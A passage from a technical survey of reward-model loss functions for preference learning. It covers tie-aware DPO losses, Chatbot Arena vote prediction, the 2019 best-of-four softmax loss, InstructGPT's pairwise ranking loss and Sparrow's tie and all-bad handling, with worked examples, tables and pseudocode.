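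They set θ at 5, the best of four values in a separate test on data without ties. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and it won well over half the comparisons when all the pairs were ties. In that last case, training should leave the Rao–Kupper model unchanged, because DPO starts with every margin at zero, where a tie has no gradient. Ordinary DPO, however, was trained on the same pairs as if each had a real winner. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false winners do harm than that training on ties helps.

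To construct ties for translation, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence with BLOOMZ and scored them against a human translation using BLEURT, an automatic metric. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and 800 of each for French to English. For summarization, they trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on human preferences, then labeled the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie.

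Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better text as the winner, made the results worse on all three tasks. With the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss, models trained on both clear and tied pairs reached about the same best performance as DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the reference model.

The clearest benefit was in recognizing ties. Chen and colleagues tested whether the trained models could sort new translation pairs into clear preferences and ties, half of each, by choosing the outcome with the highest probability. The table gives the accuracy with β at 0.1:

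| Training | Rule used to sort pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | Rao–Kupper | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | Rao–Kupper | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao–Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | Rao–Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | Davidson | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | Davidson | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
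| Davidson loss, clear and tied pairs | Davidson | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

Part of the difference between the two rules comes from their parameters. With θ = 3, a tie is the most likely outcome for margins below 0.85, and with ν = 2 for margins below 1.39, so the Davidson rule calls more pairs ties. (If equal completions tie less than one time in three, a tie is never the most likely outcome, and a test of this kind would find no ties at all.)

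When trained without ties, DPO produced confident preferences on pairs that the metric scored as equal. The margins on tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so most of these pairs had a predicted probability near 1 for one output or the other. The Rao–Kupper loss reduced the standard deviation to 1.3 and the Davidson loss to 2.0. This matters if a developer uses the margins to measure confidence.

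### TODO and human ties

Guo and colleagues took most of their ties from UltraFeedback, where they counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same quality score. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 pairs with four different shares of ties. In ordinary DPO, one of the tied responses counted as the winner. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 Turbo graded:

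| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, including the two in which the training data had no ties. In those two, the Rao–Kupper loss only adds a threshold that the winner's margin has to exceed, so some of TODO's advantage doesn't come from tied pairs. For Mistral, more ties meant lower scores under both methods. For Llama 3, TODO did best with 20% ties. The training sets had a fixed size, so each tie replaced a decisive pair, which makes this a strict test of whether ties are useful.

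A second dataset, from Chatbot Arena, contained ties from people who had voted on pairs of answers. With a threshold of 0.1, including 17% ties in the training data raised TODO's accuracy on test pairs from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. TODO's gain shrank to 0.9 points at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.3 points at 0.5, and at 0.8 the ties lowered its accuracy by 0.9 points. On UltraFeedback, ties lowered TODO's accuracy at all three thresholds where results with and without ties could be compared.

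These experiments show fairly consistently that tied pairs hurt when a loss treats one side as the winner, and that a tie-aware loss removes most of the harm. The evidence that ties improve the final model is mixed. The experiments also didn't test the simplest alternative to a tie-aware loss, which is ordinary DPO with half labels for the tied pairs.

### Predicting votes in Chatbot Arena

Later work applied the same models to larger sets of human votes. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a preference predictor on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The predictor takes only the prompt as input and outputs a score for each of 130 language models. The difference between two models' scores predicts which model's answer a voter will prefer on that prompt.

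Voters can choose A, B, "tie" or "tie (both bad)". One version of the predictor handles ordinary ties with Rao–Kupper and outputs the threshold along with the scores, so the threshold depends on the prompt. This makes sense because two correct answers to a factual question may be almost interchangeable, while two poems rarely are.

A vote of "both bad" needs something more. The Rao–Kupper model uses only the margin, which is the same for two excellent answers as for two terrible ones. Frick and colleagues add an imaginary bad model with a score of zero. With $\varphi = e^s$ for each model's score and λ as the tie parameter,

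$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A + \lambda\varphi_B + 1}, \qquad P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + \varphi_A + \varphi_B},$$

and an ordinary tie takes what remains after A, B and "both bad". With λ = 2 and two equal scores, the probabilities are:

| Score of each model | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.251 | 0.155 |
| −1 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.074 | 0.576 |

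The margin is zero in both rows, but the prediction now changes with the level of the scores, so the "both bad" votes fix the zero point of the scale. A high score then means an answer is likely to be acceptable, as well as better than its rival.

Frick and colleagues measured log loss on 41,507 held-out comparisons between 34 models. Their baseline was an ordinary leaderboard, which gives each model the same score on every prompt. In their chart, the best predictor improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes. Log loss fell as they used more votes and larger models.

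They also used the version with "both bad" votes to send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025, the best of these systems reached first place on Chatbot Arena with 1,389 points, 25 more than the best single model it could choose. These results mainly show the value of predicting scores from the prompt, and they don't measure how much the tie and "both bad" votes contributed.

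In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. Voters chose A in 34% of cases and B in 35%, declared a tie in 17% and rejected both answers in 15%. A predictor that used only decisive votes would discard almost a third of the data.

Fradkin and colleagues treat "both bad" votes and ordinary ties differently. They model a "both bad" vote as a third option in a softmax, with its own score that depends on the prompt, and count a tie as half a win for each answer, as in WebGPT. This is a reasonable compromise, since a "both bad" vote contains information about absolute quality that a half-win label can't record, while a tie mostly indicates that the margin between the answers is small.

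### When the extra parameter is worth it

One extra parameter adds almost no computation, but a single value may not suit all judges and prompts. The number of pairs judged to be ties in the same data differed by a factor of four between Llama and Qwen. Guo and colleagues found ties in 17.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 29.4% of an older set of Chatbot Arena votes. In Arnaudo and colleagues' study, the fitted values of ν differed by two orders of magnitude across features, though the third outcome there is that the judge didn't mention the feature.

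If the tie parameter is the same for everyone, differences in how readily judges call ties can distort the fitted scores. Suppose a lenient judge follows Rao–Kupper with θ = 5 and compares two completions with a true margin of 1. This judge prefers the better one 35% of the time, the worse one 7% of the time, and calls the rest ties. A model with θ fixed at 2 would fit a margin of only 0.54 to these votes, which preserves the order but understates the difference. Prompt-to-Leaderboard avoids part of this problem by adjusting the threshold to the prompt, and a developer who knows who cast each vote could also give each judge a separate value.

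The measured gains in ranking are modest. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, trained a reward model for generated videos with Rao–Kupper probabilities and θ = 5. Five annotators rated each video on three criteria, and two videos tied if their weighted totals differed by at most one point. The table compares this loss with the plain pairwise logistic loss on two benchmarks, with and without ties in the test labels:

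| Test | Pairwise logistic loss | Rao–Kupper loss |
|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench, with ties | 71.89% | 72.24% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, without ties | 85.92% | 86.63% |
| GenAI-Bench, with ties | 56.38% | 59.85% |
| GenAI-Bench, without ties | 76.71% | 78.44% |

The gains range from 0.4 to 3.5 points. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the ties, because Cheng and colleagues' formula for their complete training loss has no tie term.

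If a developer only wants to keep the best of several completions, half labels are probably enough, because they use the same ties without adding a parameter to tune. A third outcome is more useful when the size of the margin matters, and necessary when the predictor must estimate how often people will vote for a tie. In that case, the developer should probably learn the tie parameter from the votes and let it vary with the prompt.

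## The 2019 best-of-four reward model: softmax with one preferred completion

In September 2019, two years before WebGPT, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They asked labelers to choose the best of four completions of a prompt, instead of the better of two, and fitted a reward model's scores to those choices with a softmax over all four. The reward model was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a new linear head. Its scores guided reinforcement learning on four tasks: continuing a story cheerfully, continuing it with vivid physical detail, summarizing news articles and summarizing Reddit posts.

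### One choice out of four

Ziegler and colleagues used four options because a labeler reads the prompt only once, however many completions follow it. The texts to summarize had up to 500 tokens and the summaries up to 75, so a labeler read at most 800 tokens to pick one summary over three others. Comparing three separate pairs would have meant reading up to 1,950 tokens. Separate pairs give somewhat more information, since three independent answers have eight possible outcomes and a best-of-four choice has only four, but not enough to justify more than twice the reading.

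An earlier version of the project asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the language model changed. When most ratings were 7 or 8, careless labelers could pass the quality checks with simple strategies.

With 5,000 choices for each of the two story tasks, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vividness. Using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices, and the language model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, which would mean the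 reward model learned this shortcut along with the labelers' preferences.

The labels were also noisy. On a sample of 100 questions for each of two tasks, the rates at which two people picked the same completion were:

| Who chose | Cheerful stories | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a hired labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two hired labelers | 38% | 46% |
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |

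These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and hired labelers, apparently because two rows were mixed up.

Judges often find it harder to agree on the best of four answers than on the better of two. Suppose two judges independently choose among the answers about the blue sky with the softmax probabilities of 0.598, 0.220, 0.133 and 0.049. They agree on the best answer 43% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities), but they agree on an average pair of the same answers 67% of the time. So the hired labelers' figures are low, but not as low as they look next to the rates of 70% or more that are common for pairs.

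### The loss and its gradient

The loss for one list is the negative log probability of the completion that the judge picked. With $w$ for the winner,

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \log \sum_j e^{s_j} - s_w.$$

The equation printed in the 2019 paper lacks the minus sign. Minimizing it as printed would push the winner's score down. (A real sign error did get into the project's code at one point. It flipped the reward and the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the language model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which labelers were supposed to rate very low.)

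The first term on the right, the log-sum-exp, is a smooth version of the maximum. For four scores, it lies between the highest score and the highest score plus log 4. The loss is therefore small only when the winner's score is well above the others. For the answers about the sky, the exponentials of the scores add up to 12.363, whose logarithm is 2.515. If the judge picks A, the loss is 2.515 − 2.0 = 0.515.

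The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to a score $s_i$ is $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, which is the predicted probability $p_i$. The second term subtracts 1 for the winner and nothing for the others. The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = p_i - t_i.$$

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
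| Predicted probability | 0.598 | 0.220 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| Target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | −0.402 | 0.220 | 0.133 | 0.049 |

Training raises A's score with a strength of 0.402 and lowers the other three by the same total amount. The gradients add up to zero because the predictions and the targets each sum to one, so the loss can't determine the overall level of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues set that level by normalizing the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This also rescales the differences between scores, so a difference of 1 no longer has to correspond to odds of 2.72 to 1.

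### Computing the loss safely

A direct implementation of the formula can fail because exponentials grow so quickly. In 16-bit half precision, the largest number is 65,504, so a score of 12 already overflows. In 32-bit arithmetic, a score of 89 does. The usual remedy is to subtract the highest score $m$ first:

$$\log \sum_j e^{s_j} = m + \log \sum_j e^{s_j - m}.$$

The largest exponential is now exactly 1, so none of them can overflow and their sum can't be zero. Computing the softmax and then taking its logarithm is less safe, because a very small probability can round to zero and make the loss infinite.

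Lists of different lengths need padding, as they do for the margin matrix, but the right dummy score is different. In the margin matrix it should be zero. In a softmax, a dummy score of zero would compete with the real completions. Take a prompt with only A and B, padded to four places. The correct loss if A wins is 0.313, but two dummy scores of zero raise it to 0.494. A dummy score of minus infinity has an exponential of zero and drops out of the sum:

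```
# scores[b, i]   score of completion i for prompt b
# valid[b, i]    True for a real completion, False for padding
# winner[b]      position of the completion the judge picked

s    = where(valid, scores, -inf)
top  = s.max(axis=1)
lse  = top + log(exp(s - top[:, None]).sum(axis=1))
loss = (lse - s[arange(len(s)), winner]).mean()
```

The code looks up the winner's score by its position because multiplying a target of zero by a padded item's log probability of minus infinity would give an undefined value. A list that contains only padding still gives an undefined value, so a developer should remove such lists first.

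Optax and Rax, two libraries for the numerical framework JAX, both implement this loss and accept a mask of valid items. *Ranking Losses*, in Rax's documentation, includes an example that is useful for checking new code. For scores of 2, 1 and 3 with the first item preferred, the loss is 1.4076059. By hand, $e^2 + e^1 + e^3$ is 30.193, its logarithm is 3.4076, and subtracting the preferred item's score of 2 leaves 1.4076. Both libraries expect a vector of labels rather than the preferred item's position. A list with no preferred item then has zero loss, as *RankFormer* (Buyl, Missault and Sondag, 2023) points out.

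### One softmax or three pairs

A developer who already has code for the pairwise logistic loss could split each choice into three pairs, each matching the preferred completion with one of the others. If the judge picks A, the three pairwise losses from the margin-matrix example (0.313, 0.201 and 0.079) add up to 0.594, which is more than the softmax loss of 0.515.

The softmax loss can never exceed this total. Write $x_j = e^{s_j - s_w}$ for each loser $j$. Dividing the softmax formula by $e^{s_w}$ gives the first loss below, and adding up the pairwise losses gives the second:

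$$L_{\text{softmax}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_j x_j\Big), \qquad L_{\text{pairs}} = \log \prod_j (1 + x_j).$$

Multiplying out the product gives 1, plus every $x_j$, plus products of two or more of them. All of these are positive, so the product is at least as large as the sum, and the two are equal only when there is a single loser. In the example, the sum is 1.673 and the product is 1.810. (This applies to the total of the pairwise losses. Their average, 0.198, is lower than the softmax loss, so the raw values of the two losses say little about which model is better.)

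The gradients also differ. The table shows them for the expected choice, A, and for a surprising one, D:

| Judge's pick | Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Softmax | −0.402 | 0.220 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| A | Three pairs | −0.527 | 0.269 | 0.182 | 0.076 |
| D | Softmax | 0.598 | 0.220 | 0.133 | −0.951 |
| D | Three pairs | 0.924 | 0.818 | 0.731 | −2.473 |

The softmax gradient on each loser is smaller than the pairwise one by a simple factor:

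$$p_j = (p_w + p_j)\,\sigma(s_j - s_w).$$

The factor in parentheses is the predicted probability that the best completion is one of these two. It is 0.818 for A against B and 0.647 for A against D. This probability is lower when the loser is weaker, so the softmax reduces the correction most for weak losers.

With softmax, the downward push on each loser is proportional to the exponential of its score. When B and D both lose, B gets 4.48 times as much as D, whatever the winner's score. The highest-scoring loser gets the largest push because it contributes more to the softmax denominator than the other losers. With three pairs, each correction depends only on its own margin and levels off at 1, so badly wrong pairs all receive similar corrections. When the judge picks D, A, which the model had wrongly ranked first, receives 63% of the downward push under softmax but only 37% with the three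 pairs.

With pairs, a surprising label can also move the winner's score by up to 3, instead of 1 with the softmax. Most developers average the pairs, which removes this difference but doesn't change how the correction is divided among the losers.

Despite these differences, the two losses lead to the same scores when many judges choose from the same list. Suppose the vote shares are exactly 0.598, 0.220, 0.133 and 0.049. The softmax loss is then lowest at the original scores, because the average target equals the prediction. The pairwise corrections between A and B also cancel at those scores. A gets 59.8% of the votes, each with a correction of 0.269, and B gets 22.0%, each with a correction of 0.731. Averaged over all votes, both contribute 0.161, in opposite directions.

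*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) explains when this kind of splitting is safe. If a label names the best item, the pairs lead to the correct scores with enough data, as long as all pairs from one choice have equal weight. For other partial orders, using every available pair can lead to wrong scores even with unlimited data, for example when a judge places B above C but doesn't say where D belongs relative to them.

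The choice between softmax and split pairs matters mainly when a neural network has to generalize from lists that judges label only once. Ziegler and colleagues don't compare the two losses.

### What the label leaves unknown

A judge who picks A leaves six possible orders for B, C and D. The softmax loss depends on the three losing scores only through the sum of their exponentials, so swapping the scores of B and D leaves the loss at 0.515. A single label therefore provides no information about which losing completion is better.

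The gradient nevertheless lowers B's score more than D's, which brings the two closer together even though the judge never compared them. Over many labels, the changes to B's score cancel out on average, because B should win 22% of such lists, and each win raises its score by 0.780 while each loss lowers it by 0.220. A model therefore learns the order of the weaker completions from the lists in which one of them, or a similar text, comes first. Completions as poor as D win only 5% of such lists, so the model may need many labels to separate them from slightly better ones.

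This may not matter if a developer only keeps the best of several completions. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where the language model often produces several mediocre completions and the reward model has to score the better ones higher. The label also doesn't show whether A was much better than the others or whether all four completions were bad.

Many choices together can provide enough information. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labelers with a program that always picked the continuation that scored highest under a known formula. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, reinforcement learning did nearly as well as with direct access to the formula. Human choices, however, are much noisier than the program's.

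### A guarantee about the top of the list

Search researchers long regarded the softmax loss as only loosely related to the measures they use to evaluate rankings. Bruch and colleagues proved a direct connection for lists with one relevant item, which is the same situation as one preferred completion. The winner's rank is 1 plus the number of rivals with a higher score. Each of these rivals has $s_j - s_w > 0$, so its exponential $e^{s_j - s_w}$ is greater than 1. Therefore

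$$\text{rank}(w) \le 1 + \sum_{j \ne w} e^{s_j - s_w} = \frac{1}{p_w}.$$

The reciprocal of the winner's rank is at least $p_w$, the winner's softmax probability. Over many lists, the mean reciprocal rank is at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average loss. A loss below log 2, or 0.693, on a single list means that $p_w$ is above one half, so the winner must have the highest score. The total loss of the split pairs gives a similar but weaker guarantee, because this total is never smaller than the softmax loss.

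The guarantee is most useful when labels are nearly free of noise. If judges choose among the four answers with exactly the predicted probabilities, the average loss is 1.057. The theorem then gives a lower bound of 0.347 on the mean reciprocal rank, but the true value is 0.764, and even a random order of four items reaches 0.521. With labels as noisy as those of 2019, the theorem is a good reason to consider the softmax loss sensible, but it is almost no help in judging how well a particular model ranks.

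Bruch and colleagues extended the proof to NDCG and to lists with several relevant items, but the proof doesn't hold for graded labels. They also compared the softmax loss with LambdaMART, an older method that weights each pair by its effect on the ranking measure. LambdaMART did better on both search datasets. When they replaced the five relevance grades with yes-or-no labels, its lead in NDCG@5 shrank from 5.3% to 3.1% on one dataset and from 1.7% to 0.7% on the other. The smaller lead fits the theorem, but yes-or-no labels also raised every method's results, which left less room for a gap.

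### Why a softmax describes choices

The softmax formula follows from an assumption about how people choose. Suppose the judge perceives each completion's score plus a random error and picks the one with the highest perceived value. The errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the probability of a value below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$. A wins if its perceived value is some number $u$ and the other three are all below $u$. Adding up over all values of $u$ gives

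$$P(A \text{ is best}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u - s_A)} \exp\Big(-e^{-u} \sum_j e^{s_j}\Big)\, du = \frac{e^{s_A}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Khetan and Oh describe an equivalent process that is easier to picture. Each completion has an alarm that rings after a random time with mean $e^{-s}$, and the judge picks the completion whose alarm rings first. If one alarm has twice the rate of another, it is twice as likely to be the first to ring, no matter how many other alarms there are.

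For two completions, the difference between the two Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, so the softmax reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) still uses the softmax to model the best of $K$ responses.

The model implies that the odds between two completions don't depend on the rest of the list. A beats B at 2.72 to 1 whether they are alone or on a list with C and D. This property is the choice axiom, which also underlies Davidson's model of ties. It lets a developer learn about pairs from longer lists. When either A or B wins the list of four, A is the winner with probability 0.598/(0.598 + 0.220), or 0.731, the same as in a direct comparison. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) relies on this property to estimate pairwise win rates from the winners of larger sets.

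### Near-duplicate completions

The assumption fails when a list contains several versions of the same answer. Suppose that 73.1% of judges prefer A to B in a direct comparison, and the list contains A, two close paraphrases of A, and B. If the judges who prefer A split evenly among its three versions, each version gets 24.4% of the votes and B gets 26.9%. B then receives the most votes, although most judges think it is worse than A.

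With the original scores of 2.0 for every version of A and 1.0 for B, the softmax predicts that B wins only 10.9% of the time. To fit the votes, training has to lower A's margin over B from 1.0 to −0.10. Even one paraphrase reduces the margin to 0.31, because the two versions split A's votes equally, which lowers the margin by log 2. Splitting the choices into pairs doesn't help, since the pairwise and softmax losses have the same minimum on a repeated list.

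The cause is the assumption of independent errors. A judge who overlooks a flaw in A will probably overlook it in a paraphrase of A too, so their perceived values rise and fall together. The softmax model instead gives each paraphrase an independent error, so adding one lowers the probability of every other completion by the same proportion.

This problem is more likely to affect lists of completions than most lists of products or search results, because the completions usually all come from one language model. Ziegler and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, which favor likely words and so make the samples more alike. They mention that pairs of similar outputs play a large role in their training. A language model's most common answer is also the most likely to appear several times on a list, so a best-of-four reward model may undervalue it. Removing near-duplicates before labeling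 would reduce this bias.

### InstructGPT: every pair from a ranking

OpenAI changed both the labelers' task and the loss when it trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers rank 4 to 9 completions of each prompt, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model learns from every pair in the ranking, which is 36 pairs for a ranking of nine. The training set had 33,000 prompts.

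At first, the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine completions per prompt, each completion appears in eight pairs, so a single pass trains on it up to eight times. The pairs from one prompt are also strongly correlated, because one labeler judged the same few completions.

The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average their losses, as the code for the margin matrix does:

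$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma(s_w - s_l),$$

where the sum runs over the pairs in the ranking, with the higher-ranked completion as $w$. If a labeler ranks the answers about the sky in the order A, B, C, D, the six losses add up to 1.582 and the average is 0.264. Each completion then takes part in one update per pass through the data. The model also has to read each text only once, so nine completions need nine readings, compared with 72 if it processed the 36 pairs separately. Grouping the pairs gave much better validation accuracy and log loss.

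The 2019 softmax loss already does this grouping, because each list contributes a single term. Ziegler and colleagues still trained for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of pairs. Its reward models predicted the preferences of labelers from their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model can still have room to improve when its accuracy is close to the agreement rate. In the example of the sky, two judges agree on 67% of pairs on average, but a predictor that always picks the more popular answer is right 77% of the time.

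### The cost of splitting a ranking

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyzed how much accuracy InstructGPT's method loses compared with maximizing the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking, which models the ranking as a series of softmax choices. They assumed that labelers follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly and that the score is a linear function of fixed features, as if training changed only the last layer of the reward model.

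Under these assumptions, both methods converge to the true scores. With enough data, estimates from whole rankings vary less than estimates from pairs, because the pairs from one ranking aren't independent and a loss that treats them as independent doesn't make the best use of the information. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the whole-ranking method had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater with nine items than with four.

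For limited data, the theory is less clear. The error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for whole rankings has an extra factor that makes it worse as the lists get longer, and the bound for pairs doesn't have this factor. They think this reflects a loose proof rather than a real weakness. The general argument also applies to best-of-four labels, because softmax is the exact likelihood of the choice under the model. With enough data, no standard way of splitting the choice into pairs can be more precise.

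However, longer lists don't necessarily reveal more per question. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) studies how many questions it takes to learn softmax choice probabilities for every possible subset of $n$ items. A method that asks only about pairs needs a number of questions proportional to $n \log n$ for a given accuracy, and the paper proves that longer lists can't improve on this by more than a constant factor. The method chooses each pair based on earlier answers and asks about the same items repeatedly, whereas labelers usually see a completion only once. The paper also counts questions rather than reading time, and reading time was the reason for using four options in 2019.

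The advantage of whole rankings depends on the Plackett–Luce model being right, and near-duplicates violate its assumptions here too. Suppose 73.1% of judges rank all three versions of A in the earlier list above B, and the rest put B first. Each version of A beats B in 73.1% of the rankings, so InstructGPT's loss gives the correct margin of 1.0. The Plackett–Luce loss gives 1.53, because it counts a judge's single preference for A's explanation as three separate choices against B. The best-of-four softmax, which uses only the first place, gives −0.10. When a language model's samples are often alike, training on all the pairs from a ranking seems safer than either softmax method, even if it needs somewhat more data.

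## Sparrow: ties and all-bad lists in a softmax loss

A softmax loss with one winner cannot represent a judgement that several completions are equally good or that all of them are bad. DeepMind collected both kinds of judgement when it trained Sparrow, a dialogue agent that can search the web for evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) kept the softmax loss of the 2019 best-of-four model and added a special case for each kind of judgement.

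Sparrow's preference reward model started from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and training changed only the last 16 of its 80 layers. Raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best continuation, typically from two to five options. Sparrow used the reward model's scores to choose among eight sampled answers and as part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

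### The loss and the data

For a list in which the rater picked completion $b$, the loss is

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} - (1 - \alpha) \log \frac{e^{s_b}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} + \beta \Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)^2.$$

(The printed formula leaves out the minus sign before the softmax term, the same slip as in the 2019 paper.)

The classification loss $L_{\text{class}}$ trains extra outputs to predict whether an answer with evidence is plausible and whether the evidence supports it. These outputs are computed from the same hidden vector as the score. Glaese and colleagues found that this extra task improved the preference predictions.

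The last term keeps the scores centered near zero. For the four answers about the blue sky, the scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5 add up to 3.0, so the penalty is 9β. Its gradient is 6β for every score, so the penalty lowers them all equally and doesn't change the margins between them.

The formula can take a whole list, but Glaese and colleagues didn't use it that way. They split each comparison into triples of the best completion, one other completion and a distractor from an unrelated conversation. The third column below shows how many triples this gives if every comparison has a winner:

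| Options | Comparisons | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,177 | 11,177 |
| 2, from the earlier system GopherCite | 23,412 | 23,412 |
| 3 | 6,034 | 12,068 |
| 4 | 32,405 | 97,215 |
| 5 | 245 | 980 |

Four-option lists make up 44% of the comparisons but 67% of the triples. The winner of each four-option list also appears in three triples, a milder form of the repetition that made InstructGPT's first reward model overfit. Sparrow's reward models trained for one pass over the data.

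### The distractor

The completions on a list all answer the same prompt, so they give a ranking loss few examples of off-topic text. The distractor adds such an example. It is a real completion from elsewhere in the data, and the loss always treats it as a losing completion.

Suppose the distractor for the sky question is a polite answer about renewing a passport. If the model already scores it at −1.0, adding it to the full list raises the loss for a win by A only from 0.515 to 0.544. If the model scores it at 1.5 because of its fluent style, the loss is 0.824, and the distractor gets a downward push of 0.266, more than B's 0.161. Sparrow's three triples have losses of 0.349, 0.241 and 0.124 when the distractor's score is −1.0.

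Most distractors probably become easy to reject after some training and then contribute little, like the random passages in RankT5's lists. They also don't give the scores a fixed zero, because the model scores them as answers to the same prompt.

### A tie across the whole list

In some of the data collections, raters could call a comparison a tie. The target is then uniform, with an equal share for each option. For two completions, this is the half label from WebGPT. For a list of $K$, the loss is the log-sum-exp minus the average score:

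$$L_{\text{tie}} = \log \sum_i e^{s_i} - \frac{1}{K} \sum_i s_i.$$

If a rater calls all four answers about the sky equal, the loss is 2.515 − 0.75 = 1.765. The lowest possible loss for this rating is log 4, or 1.386, when all the scores are the same.

The gradient is each predicted probability minus 0.25, which is 0.348 for A, −0.030 for B, −0.117 for C and −0.201 for D. Training therefore lowers A's score and raises the others. B's score rises slightly even though it is above the average of the four, because A's probability is so large that B's is only 0.220, below 0.25. Half labels on all six pairs would lower B's score instead, since B is ahead in two of its three pairs.

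### A phantom option for lists that are all bad

When raters marked every completion as bad, Glaese and colleagues computed the loss as if a "phantom" option with a score of 0 had been on the list and won. Since $e^0 = 1$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{bad}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{s_i}\Big).$$

For the four answers, the loss is log 13.363, or 2.592. The gradients are the predicted probabilities, 0.553, 0.203, 0.123 and 0.045, so every score falls, and A's falls fastest. A list with an ordinary winner can't lower every score, because its gradients always add up to zero.

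A phantom that is present on every list, including those with a winner, fixes the zero point, like the imaginary bad model in Prompt-to-Leaderboard. The table shows what happens when all four scores shift by the same constant:

| Constant added | A wins, no phantom on the list | A wins, phantom on the list | Phantom wins | Predicted chance that the phantom wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.515 | 0.544 | 3.544 | 0.029 |
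| 0 | 0.515 | 0.592 | 2.592 | 0.075 |
| −1 | 0.515 | 0.713 | 1.713 | 0.180 |
| −2 | 0.515 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.374 |

When every list includes the phantom, the real completions' scores rise overall when one of them wins and fall when the phantom wins. If raters reject 18% of lists like this one, the two effects balance when the scores are 1.0, 0, −0.5 and −1.5.

Sparrow's phantom appears only on the lists that raters rejected, so it can only push scores down. On its own, it would let training reduce the loss forever by lowering every score. The penalty on the squared sum of the scores counteracts this. With β at 0.01 (a made-up value) and no classification loss, four equally bad completions would settle at scores of about −1.5.

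This also affects the meaning of a zero score, which Glaese and colleagues describe as the expected average. Their loss therefore treats "all bad" as "worse than average". If raters rejected most lists, the penalty would still pull the average score toward zero, so an answer that most raters would reject could score zero.

The level matters in Sparrow because it combines the preference score with the predictions of a second model, which estimates the probability that an answer follows each of $n$ rules. When Sparrow chooses among samples, it ranks them by

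$$\sigma(s - \bar{s}) \times \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{n} r_k\Big)^{1/n},$$

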